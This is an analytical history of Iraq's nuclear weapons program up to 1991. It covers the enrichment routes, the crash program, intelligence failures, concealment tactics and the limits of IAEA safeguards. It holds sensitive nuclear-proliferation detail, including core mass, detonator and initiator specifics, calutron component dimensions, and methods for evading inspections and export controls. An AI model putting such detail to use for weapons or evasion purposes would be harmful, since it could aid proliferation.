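Iraq pursued several other methods mainly to make LEU for the separators. The diffusion group planned several hundred stages to produce 4 to 5 tonnes a year of uranium enriched to 3 to 4%. It made one porous barrier, of anodized aluminum, that measurably separated isotopes in the laboratory, but engineers usually consider this material too fragile for a plant. Attempts to copy foreign compressors failed, and Iraq says it stopped the work in 1989. Hamza claimed that Iraqi scientists perfected the barrier in 1993, while inspectors were in the country, but the IAEA found no sign of such work.

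Chemists at Tuwaitha tried both the French solvent process and the Japanese resin process. According to FAS's *Early Western Assessments*, Iraqis reportedly got much of the French design by pressing for technical details while negotiating a license, then breaking off talks just before signing. By late 1990 the Iraqis favored a hybrid plant that would make up to 5 tonnes a year of uranium enriched to 4 to 8%, but it was still a concept. The CIA believed that Iraq had also built a small pilot plant, which the bombing apparently destroyed. Iraq said that it had only designed one. Bombs and Iraqi crews wrecked the laboratories, so it is hard to tell which account is right.

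The laser group had made little progress by 1987, when Iraq moved many of the group's staff to other work. Iraqi scientists separated about 5 grams of plutonium from reactor fuel, roughly half of it in breach of Iraq's safeguards agreement. They also designed a 40-megawatt reactor that could have made 8 to 10 kg of plutonium a year. Iraq shelved the reactor in 1988, citing a shortage of heavy water and competition with enrichment for skilled people.

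### The bomb

Organized work on the weapon itself began in April 1987, when a team under Kamel studied what a bomb program would need. According to the Iraq Survey Group, Iraq started building the Al Atheer complex in August 1988 to develop and make the weapons. Most of the explosives work took place at Al Qaqaa, a state arms establishment.

Iraq concentrated on implosion. In this design, explosive charges called lenses turn many separate detonations into a single inward shock wave that squeezes the uranium, and an initiator releases neutrons at the right moment to start the chain reaction. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* reports an IAEA inspector's description of the planned weapon, which had a solid core of about 18 kg of weapon-grade uranium inside a few centimeters of natural uranium and a shell of hardened iron. That is 3 kg more than the EMIS program's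 goal of 15 kg, which might therefore not have been enough for this version.

The designers had made real progress. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapon Program Profile*, they had tested a system for firing 32 detonators together, with satisfactory results, and had made flat lenses up to 12 cm across. They had also produced small amounts of polonium and tritium in a reactor for the initiator. In 1992, Davis and Kay thought Iraq was struggling with its capacitors and detonators, but they did not have the papers Iraq released in 1995.

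The Wisconsin Project overstates Iraq's progress when it concludes that Iraq had a successful design and lacked only the uranium. In a later summary, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, the IAEA credited Iraq with major progress but said it still faced "significant hurdles" before it could finish a first device. Albright identifies two of these hurdles, the unsettled designs of the lenses and the initiator. The Iraqi designers told the IAEA that they had a few problems left in January 1991 and could have finished close to schedule.

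Fitting the weapon to a missile would have taken longer. The design nearing completion in early 1991 was about 120 cm across, too wide for Iraq's Al Hussein missile, which could carry a warhead no wider than 70 to 80 cm. Iraq was developing a larger missile that could have carried this design 1,200 km, but did not expect to finish it until 1993. Jaffar told inspectors that Iraq would not have tested a bomb until it had several.

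### The crash program of August 1990

In mid-August 1990, about two weeks after the invasion of Kuwait, Kamel ordered a bomb built from the safeguarded reactor fuel within six months, by about the end of February 1991.

Iraq had more usable fuel than outsiders publicly assumed at the time. It declared 175 fuel elements containing 39.5 kg of HEU at an average enrichment of 84%. Milhollin had counted about 22 kg in November 1990, probably because he left out Soviet fuel that had become highly radioactive in the reactor. The recovery plant was to yield 26 kg within two to three months according to the Wisconsin Project, and about 25 kg according to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks. Both figures are close to the 26.0 kg in the fresh and lightly irradiated elements, which were the easiest to handle.

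Iraq divided the work into separate projects, which had reached very different stages when the bombing began on 17 January 1991. The table is based on Albright and the IAEA.

| Task | Plan | State in mid-January 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Recover the HEU (Project 601) | Dissolve the fuel in shielded cells at Tuwaitha, one element a day | Equipment installed and tested without radioactive material; staff had cut the ends off one fresh element |
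| Make uranium metal (Project 602) | Turn the recovered solution into metal buttons of about 250 g | Most construction and trial runs complete |
| Enrich the Soviet HEU to 93% (Project 521C) | Run it through about 50 centrifuges at Rashdiya | Building nearly ready; only about 20 acceptable rotors |
| Build the explosive device | Finish the lenses and initiator, then cast the HEU parts | Both designs unfinished |
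| Fit it to a missile | Modify the Al Hussein to carry a package 80 cm wide | In design; Iraqis estimated six more months |

The centrifuges were furthest behind. In December 1990 the group expected to start feeding uranium into them in July 1991 and to have the enriched material three to six months later, between October 1991 and January 1992. Albright doubts that the group could have met even this schedule, because the embargo had cut off the supply of parts.

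Iraq might have built a bomb without the centrifuges. Hamza said his colleagues calculated how to build one from uranium enriched to less than 90%. Mixing all the fresh and lightly irradiated fuel would have given them 26 kg enriched to about 86%, before processing losses. Those losses would have been considerable, because melting many small buttons together wastes more metal than melting a few large ones. A second bomb from the same fuel was therefore unlikely.

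The inspectors concluded that Iraq could not have met the six-month deadline. Several of them thought it could have finished a device by the end of 1991, or perhaps by mid-1991, if it had solved its remaining problems. Iraqi scientists told the IAEA they could not have assembled one before the end of 1992. The gap may depend partly on whether the bomb had to wait for the centrifuges and partly on the Iraqis' habit of understating their abilities, which the IAEA noted in the same discussions.

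Kamel is an unreliable source on this question. According to the political scientist Braut-Hegghammer's *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (2016), he wrongly told Saddam in the autumn of 1990 that Iraq was on the threshold of having nuclear weapons. After his defection, he reportedly claimed that Iraq had been three months from completing a weapon. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee thought this very unlikely, according to *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, a section of the Iraq Inquiry's report.

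It is still unclear whether Iraq had meant to divert the fuel all along. Iraq says it had not considered this before the invasion, but Albright reports strong suspicions that it had. The IAEA supports Iraq's account by arguing that a plan for a bomb in 1991 would also have required a smaller missile warhead by then, and that work on one should have begun well before August 1990. That is reasonable evidence about the missile, but Iraq could have wanted a bomb in 1991 without being able to deliver it.

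### How many people and how much money

Davis and Kay estimate that the program employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, as Kay had told the Senate in October 1991. They put the total value of the equipment and personnel used between 1981 and 1991 at perhaps $5 to 10 billion. Albright's figure of more than $1 billion covers only enrichment, but enrichment was by far the largest part of the program, so it is hard to see where another $4 to 9 billion would have gone.

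One way to check is to look at the Tarmiya complex, which Davis and Kay estimated cost $2 to 3 billion. In the Iraqi papers that Albright used, the buildings and power station come to only $165 million. For the total to reach $2 billion, each of the 90 planned separators would have had to cost about $20 million. That seems far too much for machines that Iraqi factories finished from rough iron castings, even including power supplies and vacuum pumps. Davis and Kay may have been estimating what a Western country would have paid for the same plant. Until accounts are available, "more than $1 billion" is the safer figure.

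The staff numbers are equally imprecise. The Iraq Survey Group found that the program had "several thousand personnel" when it ended. In 1993 the CIA told Congress that Iraq probably still had more than 7,000 nuclear scientists and technicians, so the 7,000 in Kay's testimony may include technicians too. The 20,000 workers presumably include builders and factory workers whom the Survey Group did not count. Albright thinks only a few hundred people were indispensable.

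### What the estimates got right and wrong

American analysts were late but broadly right about the existence of a weapons program. The CIA could not identify one in 1983, a year after the EMIS experiments began, but by 1989 the DIA believed that Iraq had one. According to FAS, by early 1990 Western analysts were certain that Iraq intended to build a secret centrifuge plant, correctly judged that it was at an early stage, and had indications that Al Qaqaa was working on the non-nuclear parts of a bomb.

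Analysts were badly wrong about how Iraq would enrich uranium, because they missed EMIS, the method most likely to produce its first weapon. Davis and Kay call the failure to consider EMIS a major error by intelligence agencies, the IAEA and independent experts alike. Analysts did know about Iraq's centrifuge work, which might eventually have mattered more. In Albright's speculative year-by-year projection of what Iraq could have made without the war, centrifuges supply 45 of the 55 kg of weapon-grade uranium produced each year from 1997. But in the same projection Iraq has 14 kg by the end of 1994, almost enough for a first bomb, and 10 kg of that comes from EMIS.

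Analysts underestimated the number of nuclear sites by roughly a factor of ten. The American target list of 16 January 1991 contained two nuclear targets, but inspectors later found more than twenty sites, sixteen of which they called main facilities. The exact count depends partly on how a site is defined, but no definition closes the gap. No one found Rashdiya or Al Furat during the war, although they were the centers of the one enrichment program that analysts had identified.

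The underestimate of the program's scale is harder to measure, because the declassified passages contain no prewar figure for Iraq's staff or budget. But even on the lowest figures for people and money, Iraq's program was of a different kind from the one the estimates described. In 1985 the CIA doubted that Iraq's workforce could run advanced plants alone, and in 1990 outside experts were discussing a handful of experimental centrifuges. Iraq actually had an industrial plant with eight large separators running, a twin plant almost built, a factory for the feed material, and several thousand staff.

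### How near Iraq was to a bomb

Davis and Kay wrote that the EMIS plant had put Iraq 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb. If they were counting from the start of the air war, Iraq would have reached that point between mid-1992 and mid-1993. Their estimate relies on the generous early view of the separators, which the production records do not support.

Albright started from Iraq's own installation schedule and added the known delays of 6 to 12 months. Tarmiya's last separators would then have been installed between mid-1993 and January 1994, and the plant could have produced its first goal quantity from natural uranium no earlier than mid-1993. LEU feed might have moved this up to the first half of 1992, but Iraq had found none to buy, and using its safeguarded stock would have risked discovery. Albright also expected the separators' technical problems to add at least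 a year or two. This suggests that Iraq would have had its first goal quantity between mid-1994 and mid-1995, or later, and would then have had to make it into a bomb.

Even this assumes that the machines would have improved greatly, since Albright's projection has Tarmiya making 10 kg a year from 1995. The main reason to doubt the projection is that the program had repeatedly missed its deadlines.

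According to *Unclear Physics* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2016), the leading scientists promised Saddam in 1985 that they would achieve a major breakthrough by 1990, without specifying what it would be. In April 1987 a nervous Jaffar reported that they could not meet the deadline, because EMIS was still not giving reliable results in pilot trials. Iraq signed the building contract for Tarmiya that month. For a time nobody told Saddam about the delays. When they became impossible to hide, the scientists blamed Kamel's organization, and Saddam then put Kamel in charge of the program. Kamel threatened to imprison anyone who caused delays on purpose, but never carried out the threat.

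She attributes this to the way Saddam ruled. He had weakened the state's institutions to protect his own power, so nobody could properly plan or review a complicated project, and competing agencies spent their time blaming one another. Hymans (2023) finds that all seven countries that started dedicated weapons projects before 1970 succeeded fairly quickly, but only three of the ten that started later had succeeded. Six of the later projects had failed, and of those only Iraq's had made much progress.

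This history makes the shortest estimates look less plausible, but it doesn't rule out an Iraqi bomb. Braut-Hegghammer herself believes Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons in the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait, because Kamel's reorganization and purchases from Germany had begun to show results. The table compares the main dates.

| Source | What it dates | Date |
|---|---|---|
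| NIE 36.2, 1989 | A device, with foreign technical help | Mid-to-late 1990s |
| Joint Intelligence Committee, 1990 | A device from Iraq's own material | Late 1994 at the earliest |
| Davis and Kay | Material for a bomb from EMIS | Mid-1992 to mid-1993, counting from January 1991 |
| IAEA, 1996 | A device from Iraq's own HEU | Not before late 1992 |
| Albright | 15 kg from EMIS with natural uranium | Mid-1993 at the earliest, probably a year or two later |
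| CIA, 2002 | HEU for one weapon from centrifuges | Mid-to-late 1990s |
| Braut-Hegghammer | Nuclear weapons | Mid-1990s |

If Albright's later dates are about right, the earliest date in NIE 36.2 was off by perhaps a year, and possibly not at all. The State and Energy departments, which dissented in favor of the late 1990s, did somewhat worse. The British committee came closest, although it assumed that Iraq was using only centrifuges. Nobody can be sure how accurate these estimates were, because the war ended the program before it could succeed or fail.

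The accuracy of the estimated date owed a lot to luck. Analysts did not know about most of the effort, which should have made their estimate much too late, but they also did not know how badly the separators ran. The NIE had also made its forecast conditional on foreign technical assistance, which German engineers had been providing since August 1988. FAS records that in early 1990 Western analysts still had no evidence of direct foreign support.

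The April 1991 estimate that Iraq would not build its own bomb until the next century may also have been less wrong than it seemed at the time. In 1993, when the CIA knew the program well, it told Congress that if sanctions and inspections both ended, Iraq would need five to seven years, or until 1998 to 2000, to make enough material for a bomb.

### Had the November 1990 warning been right?

President Bush's warning in November 1990 was based on what Iraq could do with its safeguarded fuel, and in several respects it described the crash program quite well. Officials correctly identified the source of uranium and expected a single crude device. The Middle East Policy Council's article quotes the intelligence estimate behind the warning as "six months to a year" for a device too big for a missile. That meant between May and November 1991, close to the inspectors' later range of mid-1991 to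 the end of that year. The size of Iraq's design supports the point about missiles.

But the officials were describing what Iraq could do, and they had no new evidence that it was doing it. Their timetable was also close to the shortest that inspectors later thought feasible. If the Iraqi scientists were honest in giving late 1992 as their date, Saddam was still two years from a bomb when the president warned against measuring Iraq's timetable in years.

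The skeptics of 1990 did no better. Milhollin was right that the fuel would be awkward to process, and probably right that no bomb was imminent. But he and others saw no real short-term risk while technicians at Tuwaitha were fitting out the cells to dissolve the fuel. The British committee had taken some comfort from the IAEA's finding in November that the fuel was still in place, but according to the Middle East Policy Council's article, Iraq had planned to start diverting it only after that inspection.

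## What satellites, bombing and routine inspections had shown

Outsiders had seen some of Iraq's most important nuclear sites without recognizing them. Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat, the sites of the two electromagnetic enrichment plants, had reference numbers in American target files before the Gulf War. But according to the U.S. Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), planners did not list either as a nuclear target because nobody had worked out what the plants were for. At Tuwaitha, IAEA inspectors made regular visits while separators ran elsewhere on the site.

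### How Iraq disguised Tarmiya

Analysts looking for the important plants among a country's many factories check how each one is protected. Tarmiya looked unimportant because it had no fences or air defenses, but the closed military area around it kept people away.

Tarmiya's electricity supply should have been the best clue. Davis and Kay describe a 175-megawatt substation on the site, which roughly matches the combined load of 132 one-megawatt transformers for the main separator hall and 25 transformers of one to two megawatts each for the smaller hall. But an underground line brought the power from a major substation several kilometers away, and underground cables carried it on to the main hall, where the transformers stood indoors behind rows of doors. Anyone tracing overhead lines to find Iraq's heavy users of electricity would have found none leading to Tarmiya, though the on-site substation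 must have been harder to hide.

Heat from Tarmiya was a weaker clue in 1990 than the plant's size suggests. If the 132 megawatts were meant for seventy separators, each could draw just under 2 megawatts. The eight separators that Iraq had running by September 1990 could therefore have used about 15 megawatts, a ninth of what the finished hall would need. This may be why American satellites reportedly detected none of the signs of a large calutron plant.

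Kay later listed Iraq's concealment methods, and the Middle East Policy Council article quotes his list. Besides the hidden power supply and low visible security at Tarmiya, it includes constructing buildings inside other buildings at Tuwaitha, disguising whether Al Atheer was operating, and reducing the emissions that might escape from a site. Kay thought these methods showed a rather accurate understanding of what American sensors could detect and how analysts read the results. The article suggests that this understanding came partly from satellite intelligence the United States gave Baghdad during the Iran-Iraq War, which gave the Iraqis a good idea of what the satellites could see. The timing makes this plausible, since Iraq signed the contract for Tarmiya during that war, but it does not prove that the plant's designers used the knowledge.

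Kay's list also includes placing facilities underground. Hamza, the Iraqi nuclear official who defected, said Saddam built no underground facilities because Iraqi officials had learned how good satellites were at finding them. The inspections fit Hamza's version better, since a 1992 search for an underground reactor found nothing and the buildings that fooled analysts were in plain view.

### The stray attack on Tarmiya

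Early in the air war, an American plane that had been diverted from another mission fired a few rockets into Tarmiya's largest building. The next reconnaissance images showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out of it. Davis and Kay write that this response convinced planners the site was important, and large raids followed. Iraqi staff told inspectors that B-52 bombers had taken part.

The salvage effort saved much of the machinery, including most of what inspectors later photographed on the trucks at Al Fallujah. From it the Americans learned only that Iraq valued what was inside the plant, which no earlier picture had shown. At the end of the war, analysts still listed Tarmiya as a "suspected" nuclear facility.

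According to Davis and Kay, the Americans then bombed Ash Sharqat because it had identical buildings. According to the U.S. Air Force survey, however, F-111E bombers flying from Turkey and F-117 stealth aircraft attacked it as a suspected ballistic missile site, and its part in uranium enrichment became clear only very late in the war or afterwards. In his own list, Kay also says that Iraq built the two plants to the same plans but made them look different, which complicates the explanation he and Davis give.

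These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A photo analyst could match two sites by the size and layout of their halls even if the outsides differed, but the match would not show what the halls were for. Since analysts thought Tarmiya might be a missile plant, they could have classed a matching site as missile-related too. Still, only Davis and Kay report that the resemblance led to the raids, and the survey had better access to the targeting records.

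### Counting the targets

The American list of nuclear targets grew from two at the start of the war, Tuwaitha and Al Qaim, to eight by the end. On 27–28 February the DIA rated five of them destroyed, two damaged and one still operational, which suggested that the bombing had nearly achieved its aim.

Two days after the fighting stopped, the planners received a new list of eight nuclear targets to hit if the bombing resumed. Some were parts of known sites, such as Tuwaitha, that needed more bombing. Others, including Ash Sharqat, had not been connected with the nuclear program before. By the end of October inspectors had found 21 nuclear facilities. Six weeks of war, with constant reconnaissance, had raised the share of these that planners knew about from about a tenth to a little over a third.

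The damage reports were misleading mainly because they measured success against the list. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found the same problem across all of Iraq's unconventional weapons. Wartime assessments concluded that bombing had destroyed 16 of the 21 sites that planners classed as nuclear, biological or chemical, but inspectors later showed that the planners' list was incomplete. (That 21 covers three kinds of weapon and has nothing to do with the 21 nuclear facilities.)

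The table shows what Americans made of the main sites before and during the war.

| Site | Actual role | How Americans classed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuwaitha | Research, including the first separators | Nuclear target from the start |
| Al Qaim | Yellowcake production | Nuclear target from the start |
| Tarmiya | First EMIS plant | Possible centrifuge or missile plant, later "suspected" nuclear |
| Ash Sharqat | Second EMIS plant | Suspected missile site |
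| Al Atheer | Bomb development | Added to the target list in the last days of the war |
| Al Furat | Centrifuge factory | General industrial plant, not attacked |

The entry for Al Furat comes from a Pentagon briefing that the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported in October. The spokesman, Pete Williams, also said that bombing had "neutralized" Al Atheer. He overstated the damage, because enough of Al Atheer was still standing the following spring for the IAEA to have its key buildings blown up.

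Bombing also had less effect on the program than the damage to buildings suggested. After the war started, Iraqi crews moved fuel and important machines into fields near the known sites, so a bomb could destroy the right building but miss what had been in it. The U.S. Air Force survey concluded that the air campaign had only "inconvenienced" Iraq's plans for a bomb. It called this an intelligence failure, but also criticized planners for not thinking through how Iraq might protect what its leaders valued most.

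Other parts of the air war suggest that the trouble was not limited to nuclear sites. Cameras located objects well but were much less reliable for identifying them or showing whether they were working. Planners knew where the power stations were, but when the manager of the Nasiriyah station disconnected it from the grid on 19 January, before bombs had done enough damage to stop it, analysts had difficulty telling from images that it had shut down. Aircrews reported destroying about eighty of Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers, although prewar estimates had put the total in the mid-thirties, and the survey could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed even one. UN observers on the ground later found that they could not tell the best Iraqi decoys from real launchers at more than 25 yards.

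### Inside the fence at Tuwaitha

IAEA inspectors visited Tuwaitha twice a year. Thorne writes that the areas they inspected took up little more than a quarter of the site. The larger test separators started up in Building 80 in 1987, so by the end of 1990 inspectors must have visited the site at least half a dozen times while these machines were there.

Iraq tried to keep IAEA inspectors away from its secret nuclear work. Hamza said that escorts led them along fixed paths from which they could not see it, and that staff rehearsed their answers for days beforehand. Iraq also knew how the inspections worked because one of its physicists, Abdul-Wahid al-Saji, had served as an IAEA inspector. The agency did not learn of many buildings at Tuwaitha, which its inspectors had never entered, until it received aerial photographs of the site after the war.

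These tricks probably mattered less than the inspection rules. The IAEA's routine inspections covered only places where Iraq had declared nuclear material, and Iraq had declared none in Building 80. The rules dated from about 1970, when countries with large civilian industries, including West Germany and Japan, wanted inspections that would not disrupt their plants or expose commercial secrets. Iraq could have refused an inspector who asked to see a physics laboratory out of curiosity.

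Beyond routine inspections, the IAEA could call for a special inspection if it thought that a state's declarations left something out. Davis and Kay, writing in 1992, say that the agency had never used this power to look for undeclared work, and that there was no record of any treaty member asking it to do so in Iraq or giving it information that would justify it. In practice, the IAEA needed evidence of hidden work before it could look for it, but its directors had a policy of not working with intelligence agencies, the most likely source of such evidence. Davis and Kay think that governments would not have offered the IAEA intelligence before the war, and that it would probably have turned down any they did offer.

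Governments had a few leads. The DIA talking points mentioned a possible reprocessing facility at Tuwaitha, although this may have meant the Italian laboratories. According to FAS, Western analysts had also identified a chemical enrichment facility in Tuwaitha's Building 90 by the time of the war. Most, though not the French, thought it could not yet operate, and the laboratory-scale experiments that inspectors found there suggest they were right. Either lead might have justified a question, but Davis and Kay suggest that asking was less likely because the United States leaned towards Iraq during the Iran-Iraq War.

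A special inspection would have worked best at Tuwaitha. Nobody outside Iraq had a reason to ask for one at Tarmiya.

### Six grams of plutonium

Iraq also evaded safeguards at a Soviet-built reactor at Tuwaitha that the IAEA was inspecting. The reactor had a model fuel bundle meant only for display. From 1988, Iraqi staff put real fuel in the bundle, irradiated it and chemically separated about 3 grams of plutonium. They made another 3 grams from fuel elements that the IAEA had agreed to exempt from safeguards. Thorne confirms the total of 6 grams, which inspectors removed from Iraq in 1991.

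The inspectors missed it because all the declared fuel was there, and the display bundle, which was not supposed to contain nuclear material, was not in the accounts.

Six grams of plutonium is less than a thousandth of the 8 kg that the IAEA treats as a significant quantity. An inspection system designed to detect the loss of kilograms could miss it and still be working as intended. Separating it was valuable to Iraq as practice, because its chemists learned the process without outsiders noticing.

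The time between inspections left a more dangerous gap. Under the crash program, Iraq planned to have the uranium from its reactor fuel ready for the final stage of weapon-making by April 1991, according to the Middle East Policy Council article. Inspectors had visited in November 1990 and were next due around May. If Iraq had kept to its timetable, they would have discovered that the fuel was missing only after Iraq had turned it into bomb parts.

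### New powers for inspectors

Unlike routine inspectors, the inspectors who went to Iraq after the war worked from lists of places that governments had drawn from agents' reports and overhead images, with a reason for visiting each one. According to Davis and Kay, every visit taught the teams more about what evidence to look for, so they returned to places and papers they had already examined. Ordinary safeguards could not copy all of this, because it depended on a defeated country and a Security Council willing to apply pressure. But the IAEA could start accepting intelligence, and in February 1992 its Board of Governors, which represents member states, reaffirmed that the agency could demand special inspections at undeclared places.

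North Korea soon tested that power. In 1992 it told the IAEA that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams. Laboratory analysis of samples from the plant pointed to several rounds of separation, and American satellite images showed two places that looked like hidden stores of nuclear waste. In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, and the next month it announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency had caught a false declaration, which it had failed to do in Iraq before the war, but it could not establish how much plutonium was missing.

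The samples from North Korea showed how much inspectors could learn from dust. In environmental sampling, inspectors wipe floors, walls and equipment with cotton cloths. Laboratories then search the cloths for particles of uranium or plutonium, often only a few thousandths of a millimeter across, and measure their isotopes. Enrichment leaves some particles with more uranium-235 than natural uranium and others with less, and cleaning all of them out of a building is very difficult. The IAEA made the method a regular part of safeguards in the mid-1990s.

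In May 1997 the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its safeguards agreement. A state that does so must declare much more, including its uranium mines, fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, the manufacture of centrifuge parts, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can check any part of such a site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already there for an inspection. They can also ask to visit other places in the country and take samples there.

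These rules would have made Iraq's position at Tuwaitha very difficult. Iraq would have had to invent a use for Building 80 and let inspectors wipe surfaces there for samples while the separators were producing both enriched and depleted uranium. Tarmiya would have been easier to hide, because Iraq could have left it out of its declaration and inspectors would still have needed a reason to ask about one factory among hundreds. The protocol is voluntary, so Iraq might also have declined to sign it. More than 140 states have brought it into force.

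### How well the new methods have worked

South Korea is the clearest success for the wider declarations that the Additional Protocol requires. It brought the protocol into force in February 2004 and disclosed that August that its scientists had secretly enriched uranium with lasers in 2000. They had enriched about 0.2 grams, some of it to 77%. The amounts were trivial, but satellites could not have detected the work.

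Iran has been a harder case. An opposition group, not the IAEA, revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002. The next year inspectors took samples at the Kalaye Electric Company's workshop in Tehran, although Iran had at first refused to allow it and had since refurbished the building. The samples contained particles of enriched uranium, and Iran then admitted testing centrifuges there with uranium gas. But some of the particles were highly enriched, and Iran said these had arrived on second-hand centrifuge parts. The IAEA eventually found that most of the evidence supported this explanation, with Pakistan as the source. Such particles are good evidence that someone has handled enriched uranium, but they do not always show where it was enriched.

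Iran stopped applying the protocol in 2006. Three years later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France revealed a second enrichment plant, which Iran was building inside a mountain at Fordow. Their intelligence agencies had been watching the plant before Iran told the IAEA about it.

Sampling has also helped to uncover secret nuclear work in Iran, though roughly twenty years after it ended. In May 2025 the IAEA concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad, and that these sites had been part of a structured secret program that ran until the early 2000s. Inspectors had found uranium particles at Turquzabad in 2019, a few months after Israel's prime minister publicly named the site. They had to wait months for access to Varamin.

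In September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building near Deir ez-Zor, Syria. By the time inspectors arrived the following June, Syria had cleared the ruins and built over them. Uranium particles from the site helped the IAEA conclude in 2011 that the building had very likely been an undeclared reactor. In 2025 the agency reported finding more uranium particles in samples it had taken in 2024 at one of three other sites that it suspected were connected to the reactor.

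Inspectors have not been in North Korea since 2009, so the IAEA can monitor sites there only by satellite. For years it watched a complex at Kangson, near Pyongyang, that outside analysts suspected of holding centrifuges, but it could not confirm what was inside. In September 2024, North Korean state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un walking through a hall full of centrifuges. The IAEA compared the photographs with what it knew of the complex and found them consistent with the main building at Kangson.

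## What purchases, publications and people had shown

Although Iraq could disguise its buildings, it needed foreign suppliers to equip its enrichment plants, and its orders could be traced through Germany, Switzerland, Britain and the United States. By 1990 Western governments were tracking its purchases for centrifuges, but they missed its purchases for Tarmiya, largely because export controls did not cover them.

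### Why the alarms were about centrifuges

Under export controls, a government lists goods that could help to make weapons, and a company has to apply for a license to sell them abroad. Officials learn from the application what the buyer wants and who the buyer claims to be. If a product is not on the list, the company can usually ship it without any official considering what it is for.

Neither of the two international lists of sensitive nuclear exports included calutron equipment, according to a June 1991 report in *Nucleonics Week*, which the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS) summarizes. American law strictly controlled "dual-use" goods (those with both civilian and military uses) that were relevant to centrifuges, but did not control those relevant to calutrons.

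The report says that in the late 1980s a company sold Iraq $1.2 million worth of American generators, supposedly for induction welding. The generators delivered 5 amperes at 40 to 45 kilovolts, and export controls did not cover them. Officials later concluded that Iraq had wanted them as power supplies for separators, which is plausible because its test machines ran at about 35 kilovolts.

In 1990 the Commerce Department blocked a sale of vacuum pumps to Iraq because customs officers thought they would suit a centrifuge program. The attempted purchase looked like further evidence of centrifuges at the time, but officials later decided that Iraq had wanted these pumps, too, for calutrons.

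The purpose of some centrifuge equipment was much clearer. Davis and Kay mention a welding machine with a special fitting for holding rotor tubes, and they quote a UN inspection report that concluded such fittings removed most doubt about the intended use. The inspectors thought that some manufacturers might not have known Iraq was the customer, but that the middlemen certainly did.

Maraging steel, the strong alloy used for rotors, was a less certain clue. According to CNS, Albright and Hibbs reported in March 1991 that a German firm had sold Iraq a grade only marginally useful for rotors. Iraq had also ordered roughly shaped pieces of the steel from Schmiedemeccanica, a Swiss firm in which an Iraqi company based in Britain had bought an 18% share. The trade embargo stopped that order.

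Analysts inferred a weapons program from such purchases. FAS explains that Iraq had no nuclear power plants running or under construction, so it had no recognizable civilian need for enriched uranium. This was a good argument about why Iraq wanted enrichment, but it could not show that centrifuges were the only method Iraq was trying.

### Iron for the electricity authority

The iron magnet cores were probably the most conspicuous things Iraq had to buy for EMIS. *Iraq's calutrons* (Gsponer and Hurni, 1995) describes their shape from engineering drawings that became public after the war. A finished core for the large separators was a disc about 4.4 meters across and up to 70 cm thick, with faces that sloped by about 8 degrees. The slope made the magnetic field weaken slightly towards the rim, which helped focus the ion beam.

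Davis and Kay report that Iraq's State Electric Establishment ordered the cores from Europe as crude castings, to specifications meant to avoid suspicion. Factories at Al Radhwan and Al Amer then machined them to their final dimensions. The IAEA could reconstruct this only after the war, when a European foundry gave it the drawing for the castings and inspectors obtained the drawing for the finished cores in Iraq.

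A foundry manager would have had little reason to suspect a bomb program, because power stations use many heavy castings and an electricity authority was a natural customer. Even an engineer who knew about calutrons might not have recognized the rough castings as calutron parts.

The quantity was a better clue. Tarmiya needed about seventy of the large cores, and its twin would have needed as many again. Davis and Kay leave open whether purchases on an industrial scale should have made intelligence agencies ask questions. Somebody would first have had to add up the orders, which Iraq deliberately made difficult. *Iraq's Efforts to Acquire Information about Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Related Technologies* (1999), a study from ISIS, Albright's institute in Washington, quotes Hamza on the method. He would tell the chairman of the atomic energy commission what he needed, for instance for EMIS,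 and the chairman would divide the list among several ministries. They also avoided ordering two or three related items from the same company.

The CIA had described similar methods in February 1985, reporting that Iraq was splitting orders into parts that European export controls did not cover and using European firms to obtain American technology. It called this the "gray market", meaning deals that kept to the letter of a supplier's export controls but seemed to violate their intent. In one case, the US government had refused to let a company sell Iraq computer equipment for controlling a reactor, so Iraq ordered it from the company's Swiss subsidiary.

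The CIA's other examples included remote-controlled arms for handling highly radioactive material. Such goods were recognizably nuclear and fitted the expected plutonium route. The CIA also noted that European firms had supplied lasers and other equipment that might be for enrichment research, but it did not mention magnets.

The analysts also thought that Iraq's secret purchasing through front organizations and intelligence officers had achieved little and often been "spectacularly unsuccessful". Iraq may have looked clumsier than it was, because the CIA was more likely to notice failed operations than orders that looked like ordinary business.

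### The capacitors at Heathrow

In March 1990, Iraq tried to smuggle American-made capacitors through Heathrow. An implosion bomb needs capacitors that release their charge very quickly, so that its detonators fire together. John Kriese, the chairman of the Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee (JAEIC), said he thought the capacitors were the first item in the DIA talking points that was "direct" evidence of bomb design work.

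Iraq had shown interest in such parts before. According to CNS's summary of the article by Albright and Hibbs, it had bought lower-quality capacitors from another American firm in 1989. At a symposium in the United States that same year, scientists from the Al Qaqaa arms establishment asked about krytrons, fast switches that can trigger detonators.

Iraq's Foreign Ministry said that the Americans had set up the affair. In a statement reproduced in an IAEA document, its spokesman asked how an American company could have offered equipment for nuclear uses by open telex, when US intelligence monitored such messages, unless American security agencies had planned it. American agencies had run a sting operation, but that bears only on who arranged the deal, and there is other evidence that Iraq wanted the parts. Saddam later said that an Iraqi ministry had managed to make similar capacitors.

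Jon Jennekens, a former head of IAEA safeguards, later complained that the Americans and British had never shared their information about the case with the agency. He presumably meant the intelligence behind the operation, since Iraq had answered the accusation in public. Even the full file might not have helped inspectors find the enrichment plants, because the capacitors were evidence about bomb design, not about where Iraq would get its uranium.

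### Warnings in Washington

Analysts at the US Energy Department reportedly tried in 1989 to raise an alarm based on Iraq's purchases, but this is unconfirmed. The declassified parts of the DIA talking points, which review what the agencies knew in 1989 and 1990, do not mention such a warning. Some of the department's analysts may still have been worried, but they had evidently not persuaded the department that Iraq was close to a bomb, since it dissented from the 1989 NIE and estimated a later date.

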